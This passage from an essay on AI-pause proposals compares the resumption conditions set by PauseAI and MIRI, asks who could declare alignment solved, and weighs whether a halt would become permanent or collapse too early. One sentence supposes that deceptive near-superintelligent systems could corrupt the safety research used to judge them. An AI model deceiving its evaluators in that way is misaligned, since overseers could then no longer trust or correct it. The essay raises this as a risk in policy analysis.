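People would still have existing AI. Kokotajlo thinks that even if its capabilities never improved, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. PauseAI and MIRI would also allow narrow systems, which could do some of the medical research. If continued AI progress would bring only modest gains, people would give up less by halting than *AI 2040* implies. But the forecasts of rapid growth and of superintelligence both depend on the assumption that AI will soon become extremely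 capable, so someone who rejects it has less reason to want a halt.

### Who could decide that alignment is solved

PauseAI gives several conditions for resuming: developers know how to build AI safely, they can guarantee its safety, there is "a good enough consensus" on how to align AI of any power, or provably safe AI is possible. These conditions could be met decades apart. Most experts might agree that a method works long before anyone could prove it, and nobody can now prove how a large neural network will behave in a new situation. A strict demand for proof means waiting for a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about, which Alexander hopes AI researchers will eventually design.

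Outsiders could more easily check MIRI's conditions, which are that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and that experts agree on the methods. But the researchers would have built that record on systems much weaker than superintelligence, and the experts could all be wrong about whether the methods would work on stronger ones. MIRI's agreement allows inspectors to approve some training runs for safety research, and PauseAI's agency could approve larger models one at a time. Under either plan, development could therefore resume in small steps, with better evidence collected at each one. *AI 2040* would let researchers test systems closer to superintelligence, but if those systems are deceptive, they could corrupt the research that people use to judge them.

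Because nobody can fully verify alignment, officials who fear making a mistake could always ask for more evidence. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent in this way. PauseAI answers that clear conditions and a narrow ban would prevent this, but its conditions are not yet clear enough to settle an argument about whether to resume. It would help if governments agreed before the halt on who would decide, which tests they would use and how large the first step could be.

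If the estimates from *AI 2040* are roughly right, though, a halt is more likely to collapse too early than to last forever. PauseAI quotes an estimate that chips would give 16 times as much computing power for the same money after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. A collapse would make this extra computing power available all at once, with alignment still unsolved. PauseAI and MIRI would restrict work on better chips, which would make the jump smaller.
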